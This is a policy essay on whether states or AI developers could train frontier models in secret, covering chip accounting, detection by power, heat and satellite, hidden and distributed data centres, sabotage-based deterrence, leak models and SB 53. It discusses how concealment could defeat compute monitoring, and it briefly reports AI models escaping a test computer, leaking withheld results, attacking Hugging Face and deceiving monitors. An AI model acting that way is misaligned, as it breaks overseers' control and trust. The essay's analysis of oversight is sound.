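A large country could train a bigger model openly than in secret. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that just putting America's computing resources under one organisation would probably bring larger training runs forward by about a year. A government that wants the most powerful model possible therefore has a reason to take over known data centres. Building a hidden one makes sense only if the government values secrecy enough to accept a smaller model.

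Outsiders would have longer than 145 days to notice the project, because the state would first have to obtain the chips and prepare the site.

### Counting the chips

TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. A state building a hidden data centre would therefore have to buy its chips, smuggle them or take them from companies on its territory.

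The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could trace many of these as well, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, since a state cannot secretly use more chips than are missing.

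The limit is ten times the size of our imagined project. If each chip is about as powerful as an H100, the project needs only one in 200 of the world's chips, so a small error in the records could hide it. The estimate also assumes that the known owners have not lent their chips to a secret project, and it leaves out consumer graphics cards. But most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into, so a gap in the records is no evidence of a hidden cluster.

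Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't mean knowing where it is. The facilities Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, although it looked only for large sites.

Other purchases could give the project away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private paperwork might reveal a site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a covert project would be expensive enough to leave traceable payments. Investigators would have more trouble tracing payments within a government that can classify its budget; most members of Congress, for example, approved money for the Manhattan Project without knowing they were doing so.

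### Electricity, heat and buildings

By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a site with 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. Unlike homes, a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, so it would stand out in an electricity company's records.

A hidden data centre would not be the only large, constant user in an electricity company's records. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 MW. A foreign government would also need the company's cooperation to see the records. The state hiding the data centre could avoid the grid altogether by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that some reactors on aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so one or two might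 be enough.

Heat is harder to disguise, because almost all of the electricity a site uses becomes heat that it has to get rid of. Infrared images may show a building whose temperature stays within a narrow range throughout the day, and ordinary satellite images may show the cooling equipment. A site with the power of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

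*How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. The paper estimates what outsiders could detect at different sizes, if nobody tries to hide the site:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows outside | Chance of detection |
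|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | No distinctive outward sign |

Our project is ten times the largest size in the table, so an unconcealed version would be easy to find. A site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if the state hides it, though the largest sites in that range would be hard to hide. The paper notes that the 10 MW mark rests on one piece of open research, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that few people have studied concealment. It also covers only what is technically possible, not whether laws or governments would allow the necessary monitoring.

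Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an additional check on lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy. Repeated images can also reveal a site during construction, when its power supply and cooling equipment are being installed outdoors. But images will probably not show whether the computers inside use AI chips. They are also little help if the state finished construction before anyone was looking or put the data centre in an existing factory.

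Intercepted network traffic would be of limited use in finding a hidden data centre. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside the building. Traffic to the outside consists mainly of occasional downloads and uploads, and the state can stop it by disconnecting the site from the internet.

Human sources might reveal what the building is for, which images can't show. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI or advanced chips. A spy agency could watch for experts who change jobs or stop publishing, much as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

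These methods work better together, because a state that disguises a building's appearance may still have to explain its electricity use. However, the Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation, which suggests that it considers existing methods insufficient.

### Under the ground and under the sea

A state could bury its data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding chips later could be prohibitively difficult. But these estimates are for the world's largest supercomputer, buried deep enough to survive missiles. A smaller site that only has to stay hidden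 could use an old mine, with its own power supply and construction disguised as mining. Vibration sensors can detect activity underground, but someone must place them near the site, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

Putting a data centre under the sea would make it easy to cool but would make almost everything else harder. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine a cluster of the same size as the one considered here. They estimate that it would need 150 to 200 MW, which is higher than Scher and Thiergart's estimate, partly because they allow for newer and denser hardware. The cluster would consist of about 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, and existing submarine cables carry far more power than it would need.

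Repairs are the biggest problem with hiding a data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about twice an hour. Many such faults need a technician to clean or replug a cable, which is extremely difficult inside a sealed pod underwater. A rich state could install a lot of spare equipment, but it would lose time and money. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a pod of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, but the pod drew only 240 kilowatts and contained no graphics chips.

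Outsiders would have trouble finding the pods once they were running. Moving water would spread the heat until the temperature change at the surface was smaller than natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from about 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the microphones would usually have to be in the state's own waters, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds. Construction is the best time to look. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables required. Analysts can follow these ships by satellite and watch the few shipyards able to build the pods.

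Teague and colleagues conclude that a hidden data centre is more likely to be built underground, or inside what looks like an ordinary industrial building, than under the sea. The disguised building seems the most practical option, because lorries and staff can come and go without attracting attention.

### How the signs shrink

The state could spread its chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, working together on one training run. Each site would use about 6 MW, below the level at which the satellite test began to fail. Google has already trained models across several data centres. Using so many sites would probably be less efficient, but a government determined to hide the project might accept a 30% higher cost. Data would also have to travel between the sites, which would make interception more useful, although newer training methods exchange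 data less often.

Better algorithms reduce the signs further. By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued, the power needed to repeat our 145-day run would fall by a factor of 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 a year:

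| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power, using that year's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 130 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 27 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 5.6 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 1.2 MW |

After two years, the whole project would need less than 10 MW, even without being split up. These rates are averages of past progress and may not last. The state would also have to obtain the new methods and chips, which its rivals would use to build stronger models. The drop in detectable signs therefore matters more if a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a company's network, is dangerous in itself than if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else.

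Research leaves even fewer traces than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually have to test them with more compute. A state could therefore develop much of its method undetected and still be exposed when it tried the method at full scale.

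### Known buildings, unknown capabilities

Even a perfect map of the world's data centres would not reveal most of the secrets described in earlier sections. Anthropic did not hide the existence of its computers, but nobody could have learned about Claude Mythos Preview by looking at the buildings. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show which companies use it or how heavily.

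Foreign governments also have difficulty finding out what a model can do. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), given to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argued that China would have to steal Mythos to learn its capabilities, because the model was not available to test. This is slightly too strong, since Britain's AI Security Institute published some of its test results for Mythos that month. But although China knew which company had the model, it could learn only what the institute and Anthropic chose to report.

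Inspectors with access to a known site could check whether it is training a model by measuring its power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that power readings taken at least twice a second are enough to tell training from ordinary use of a finished model. Most of the disguises tested in the paper did not work well, and the few that did made training slower or less effective.

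The test looks at five minutes of readings at a time. If one in 100 of these five-minute windows gave a false alarm, a meter would raise about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for a signal that persists. Some other kinds of work also produce readings that look like training. More importantly, the meter can show that a model is being trained, but not whether it will be good at translation or at attacking banks. The meter also has to be inside or beside a site whose owner admits inspectors, so it could not help find a hidden project.

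### Deterrence that depends on detection

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta chief AI officer Alexandr Wang propose a way to keep the peace that relies on states being able to find each other's AI projects. They consider a state whose rival is racing to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly dominate all other states. They argue that the threatened state would find either outcome intolerable and sabotage the project before it succeeded, so a government that expects sabotage has little reason to start.

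Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the stand-off in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. They describe a ladder of actions:

1. spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings
2. secret sabotage, such as spoiling the training data or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations
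4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

They consider the first steps fairly easy. They say one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* likewise found that security at leading AI developers was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". Data centres are also easy to damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can stop a large cluster, and that such sites are costly to conceal.

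This evidence is mostly about commercial companies and sites whose location is known. To sabotage a hidden state project, a rival would have to find the site, work out its purpose, decide to act and carry out the attack before training ended. After that, the state could copy the finished model elsewhere, so destroying the original site would no longer eliminate it. If training took 145 days, a misjudgement like the CIA's about the first Soviet atomic bomb would leave no time to respond.

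Uncertainty could do as much harm as delay. Governments would often be unsure whether a project is dangerous, because harmless and dangerous training runs look alike from outside, and algorithmic progress may come from a few chips that nobody can find. A government that waits for proof may miss a dangerous project, but if it acts on suspicion, it may attack a data centre that serves ordinary customers and start the conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

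Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want states to use inspections as well as spying, and argue that the threat of sabotage gives each side the power to demand inspections from the other. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over them to show that they were not hiding military preparations. They also describe an idea they call speculative, in which an AI system trusted by both sides might one day examine a data centre's code and report only whether the site was creating a dangerous new model, without revealing commercial or military secrets.

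Inspections would reduce the risk of attacks on harmless sites, but they cover only places a government has declared. The threat of sabotage behind them is also weaker against a hidden site, since rivals cannot sabotage a project they have not found. But deterrence can still work when detection is uncertain. A state planning a secret project cannot be sure what its rivals know, and a moderate chance of losing work worth hundreds of billions of dollars might be enough to stop it.

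How well this works depends on what each government believes about the other's intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development partly because, without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on itself. The same fear could undermine their own proposal. If a state thought its rival had a site it could not find, it would not feel much safer for threatening the sites it could find, and it would have a strong motive to build a hidden one of its own.

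## Whether the people inside a secret AI project would keep quiet

Even if a government hid its data centre well, any of the people who worked there might talk to a journalist, a regulator or a foreign spy. The risk of exposure depends on how many people know the secret, how willing they are to tell it, and whether anyone would believe them.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to work out how long a group of a given size can keep a secret. He was interested in conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumed that N people know a secret, that each has the same small probability p of exposing it in any year, and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough. The probability that the secret has come out after t years is then

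L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here φ stands for the average number of leaks a year, and e is a constant of about 2.718.

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
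| PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unscientific forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

He then used the lowest rate, about four leaks a year for every million insiders, to favour the conspirators. His headcounts also make secrets look easier to keep. For PRISM, he counted the agency's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 people had known, the same calculation would give a rate 30 times as high. Even at the low rate, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one of the 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would give away a faked Moon landing within 3.7 years.

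Three cases are a very small sample, especially when the highest rate is 60 times the lowest. All three are also secrets that came out, which Grimes concedes could make his estimate of p too high, though he thinks his generous headcounts more than offset this. That may be true for these three cases, but nobody can check whether it is true for secrets in general.

The formula also has a mathematical flaw. Grimes calculates φ as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, and then uses it as a number of leaks a year. This caps the average at one leak a year. Even if a million people knew a secret and were all eager to talk, the calculated chance of exposure in the first year would be at most 63%. The cap makes little difference for a hoax that has supposedly lasted since 1969, but a large one for an AI project that needs only a few months of secrecy.

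Grimes (2016) fixed a different mistake in *Correction*, five weeks after publishing the original paper. In the original model, the probability that a secret had come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible because nobody can undo an exposure. He kept the limit of one leak a year when he restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

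A simpler version avoids the limit. If each of N people leaks at an average rate of p a year, independently of the others, then together they produce pN leaks a year, and

L = 1 − e^(−pNt).

For one year this gives:

| Insiders | Leaks per person per year | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, Grimes's lowest rate | 2% |
| 5,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, his highest | 71% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Over 99% |
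| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. It would mean five leaks a year from a company of 5,000, which does not seem too high for an industry whose staff often change employers and talk to reporters.

The rate and the number of insiders affect the result equally, since the formula multiplies them. However, a developer has much more control over the number. It can hardly make its staff 500 times as loyal, but it can tell ten people instead of 5,000, which alone reduces the risk from near certainty to 1%. Grimes similarly concludes that when secrets last, it is probably more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

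The assumption that one leak is enough to expose a project is doubtful, since the Manhattan Project survived more than 1,500. Insiders also don't decide independently whether to speak, because colleagues often share the same reasons for silence, and one who speaks may encourage others. Still, the simple formula fits the case of the gene-edited babies rather well. If sixty people had all known for the full 20 months, a rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year would imply only about a 10% chance that any of them would go public, so their silence is not surprising.

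### Replacing staff with AI workers

A developer could make a project more secret by having AI systems do the work, because fewer people would need to know about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a period when AI systems do most AI research and improve very quickly. It compares these systems with scientists on a secret weapons project in North Korea, whose managers might lock them in, record their conversations, interrogate them and feed them false news. Treating people this way is expensive and makes them work badly. Similar control over AI workers would cost little, since a developer can store everything they read and write and erase their memory at will.

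The essay suggests that a company could give the work of junior researchers to AI systems and move those researchers to other teams rather than dismiss them, because a wave of departures would attract attention. A few senior scientists would direct thousands of AI workers. Other AI systems would monitor the company's computers for signs of whistleblowing and identify employees who seemed likely to talk, so that managers could keep them off sensitive projects.

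One objection is that a secret project would run out of money, because investors want to see growing sales. The essay's guesses for the total cost range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with a middle range of $10 billion to $100 billion. Private investors have paid for projects of that size before, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project and the Channel Tunnel, which cost $21 billion in today's money. A company could also fund itself by using its best model to compete in a business such as finance, where good analysis is worth a lot. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 while withholding its strongest model from the public. But it had announced that model, so this is weak evidence that investors would support a company that kept its model's existence secret.

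The mathematical models of 2026 became very capable before their developers released them, which suggests that a model can improve without learning from millions of conversations with users. If it could not, its developer would be unable to keep it inside the company.

Publicity also helps companies hire good researchers, who like to work somewhere famous. This would matter less as AI systems took over more of the research.

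Foreign spies are a more serious problem. A smaller staff gives them fewer people to recruit, but it also puts more of the secret on computers, which spies can break into from abroad. The essay accepts that China would probably find out, and that governments would then have less reason to insist on secrecy. The risk of foreign spying would do little to deter a company that mainly wanted to hide its work from the public in its own country.

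The essay assumes that AI workers keep secrets better than people do, which so far is doubtful. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview posted details of its own escape from a test computer on public websites, and an OpenAI model published test results it had been told to keep private. A developer could watch its AI workers closely, but if it used other AI systems to do so, it would have to trust those as well.

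The essay concludes that a secret burst of progress is somewhat unlikely but plausible. When the essay came out, companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. By late 2026 OpenAI had such a model, but it had told the public about it.

### Why a developer would want to stay silent

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed that frontier capabilities typically exist for three to nine months before the public hears of them. GPT-4 fits this range, but Mythos became public much sooner. If 50 people knew of a capability for nine months, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it, the chance that any of them would reveal it would be less than 4%.

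He expects the gap to grow when a company builds AGI. Its leaders would fear a public backlash and competitors working harder to catch up. They might also worry that the government would stop or slow the project.

Kokotajlo nevertheless expects the company to tell the White House about the project. If the president knew nothing about it and an employee warned him, he might shut it down. But if the company had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that China must not get it, he would probably regard the same employee as a traitor. The White House could then help the company prevent leaks, or discredit anyone who talked.

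He opposes this kind of secrecy for two main reasons. First, only a few dozen people would check whether the AI systems were trustworthy, they would be working in a hurry, and nobody else could notice if they were wrong. Second, if the systems did what they were told, the few people giving the instructions would have more power than anyone has had before, and even well-meaning people might use it to protect themselves.

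To prevent this, he wants company heads to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret. He also wants companies to publish the test scores of their best internal models once those models pass a certain level, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models the companies still use internally. He wants them to publish their case that a system is safe, and to let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. These measures would not require companies to give away the models themselves.

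Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. OpenAI's rush to solve the Millennium problems after it heard rumours about its rivals suggests otherwise. Openness would therefore still intensify the race, even if Kokotajlo is right that its benefits outweigh that harm.

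### When it pays to reveal a capability

States have faced the same choice with secret weapons. Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them, but some depend on secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. After a spy ring revealed these methods, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States took years to regain some of its ability to track them.

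A weapon cannot frighten an adversary who doesn't know it exists. Announcing it may not help, because the adversary may think the announcement is a bluff. A demonstration is more convincing but shows the adversary what to defend against. Green and Long point out that states in a long peacetime rivalry have more to gain from revealing secret capabilities than most earlier research had suggested.

Two American cases illustrate how the decision to reveal a capability can depend on whether it is replaceable and whether the adversary can counter it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting the Soviet military's command systems. It was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on, so the Americans kept quiet. But in 1983, after a Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner, the American government revealed that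 it had been listening to Soviet air defence communications, which let it show that the Soviets were lying about the attack. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures.

A government can also reveal what a weapon does but hide how it works. In *Article Review 145*, a response to Green and Long's later article, Holmes (2020) argues that this can bring the political benefit without giving up the military one. He adds that a completely secret weapon may perform poorly in war because nobody has practised using it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses how a state might release partial information to make competitors waste money on defences.

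Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, but to help defenders rather than attackers. It revealed Mythos's general ability to find flaws, which is hard to counter, but not the details of the flaws.

An AI system that speeds up AI research gives its owner more reason for secrecy. The owner can benefit from the system without anyone else knowing it exists. If others find out, competitors can copy the approach or work harder, and a government can intervene.

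### Secrecy and invention

Secrecy can also make an invention possible. Most research finds that organisations do better if their staff share ideas freely, yet secretive agencies have produced radical inventions. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) tries to explain this with a mathematical model of a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who must approve it. In the model, the manager of an open agency would have to authorise even the first small test, and refuses because they would take the blame if it went wrong or caused a scandal. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the test without asking and come back with evidence if it works.

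The manager in this model does not check what the researcher is doing, even if checking costs nothing. A manager who learned about a scandalous experiment would have to stop it or share the blame, while one who didn't know about it would still benefit if it succeeded.

The first American spy satellite, CORONA, began as an Air Force project. Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles prohibited building even a mock-up without his approval and refused to fund serious development of a technology he thought unproven. Officials then planned to announce the project's cancellation and secretly restart it under the CIA, where it succeeded.

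The second case is MKULTRA, a search for methods of mind control that CIA director Allen Dulles authorised in 1953. He exempted its $300,000 budget from the usual financial checks. Its head, Sidney Gottlieb, had people dosed with LSD without their knowledge. An Army employee, Frank Olson, died after one such dose. Dulles criticised Gottlieb's judgement in a letter, but the experiments went on, and investigators did not look into the rest of the programme. By one account, only two officers knew exactly what MKULTRA was doing. It became public in the 1970s, some two decades after it began.

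These two cases illustrate the theory but don't prove it. Gottlieb never explained why he hid the details from his managers, and the Air Force and the CIA differed in more than their secrecy. The theory is also about government employees, while private companies usually tolerate more financial risk. Still, the theory gives a reason to doubt that the head of a secret AI project would always know what its researchers were doing. A director who avoided learning about a dangerous experiment could not warn anybody about it, and could later plead ignorance.

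### Why people might not believe a true leak

According to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, if an AI researcher wrote online that her company's system could now do years of research in weeks, many people would probably dismiss this as hype because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. Pointing to a new data centre would not help her much, since companies are building them anyway.

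A reader of the essay suggested that a company could also arrange a steady supply of false leaks so that the public would stop taking true ones seriously. The reader wondered whether some odd posts about OpenAI had served this purpose but offered no proof.

The essay is more hopeful about claims that an AI system has harmed somebody, because outsiders can look for the damage. The attack on Hugging Face was convincing for this reason, as the victim had announced it before OpenAI admitted responsibility. For a system that has not yet harmed anyone, the same reader thought a whistleblower would need some of the following:

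- research the system had produced, if it was clearly beyond what public models could do
- logs showing the system doing research without help
- internal papers explaining the breakthrough
- a large quantity of internal messages discussing it

The first kind of evidence is probably the strongest, especially if it is a formal proof that anyone can check. Messages and logs are weaker, because a company can call them forgeries, and AI systems have made forgery easier. None of this evidence would easily show that a model deceives the people monitoring it, and the employees who warned about such deception in November 2026 faced that difficulty.

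Collecting such evidence also takes preparation. The essay advises employees to decide in advance what would make them speak, whom they would contact and what that person would find convincing. An employee who copies documents may be breaking a contract or the law, so it is important that she know whom she can legally tell.

### What developers have to report

California has the most detailed rules in force in the United States. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The main duties of those with annual revenue above $500 million are:

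| What the developer must report | When | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| How it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | At all times, with a review every year | The public |
| A new model's intended uses and risks | By the time it deploys the model | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Usually every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
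| A critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The main gap is in the definition of "deploy", which covers only making a model available to somebody else and excludes access for outside testers. A company that uses a model only for its own research can therefore keep the model's existence and abilities from the public indefinitely. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it can stay silent about a particular model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company of this size.

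The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody is hurt or killed, or if it causes a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. The 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have made OpenAI notice the Medicare breach any sooner.

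Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. In response to opponents, they removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, among other changes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are in force, but most disclosure duties in both Europe and America begin only when a model is released. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (January 2026), a guide for Californian lawyers, described federal proposals as stalled.

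### What employees may report

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish them for telling California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and normally inform their directors quarterly. If OpenAI's board had received such reports in 2022, it might have known more about GPT-4.

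According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report that a company has broken the law, including by making false statements about risk. But SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. It is unclear which employees this covers. It might be only a few members of a safety team, or everyone who works on security.

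The danger must also be large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy property worth more than $1 billion, in a single incident. An engineer who sees a model mislead its monitors can rarely calculate how many people it might eventually kill, and LawAI fears that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

California's law does not protect contractors or outside testers, although companies often rely on them to look for dangerous behaviour. It would not have covered Nathan Labenz, whom OpenAI removed from its GPT-4 testing programme after he spoke to a director. New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors and covers reports of serious danger to even one person. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects relatives. Such protection would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Californian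 officials can fine a company no more than $10,000 for retaliating, though an employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53 does not protect employees who go to the press, as those who spoke to Axios in November did. The attorney general may share a report with legislators or the federal government, but the public has no right to see it and will get only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. Officials are therefore more likely than voters to learn of a danger sooner because of the law.

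Whistleblower protection would do little to expose a very small project. If it made each insider ten times as willing to talk, the chance of a leak from ten people in a year would rise from 1% but still be only about 10%. A secret government project could also largely escape SB 53, because the law does not count risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.
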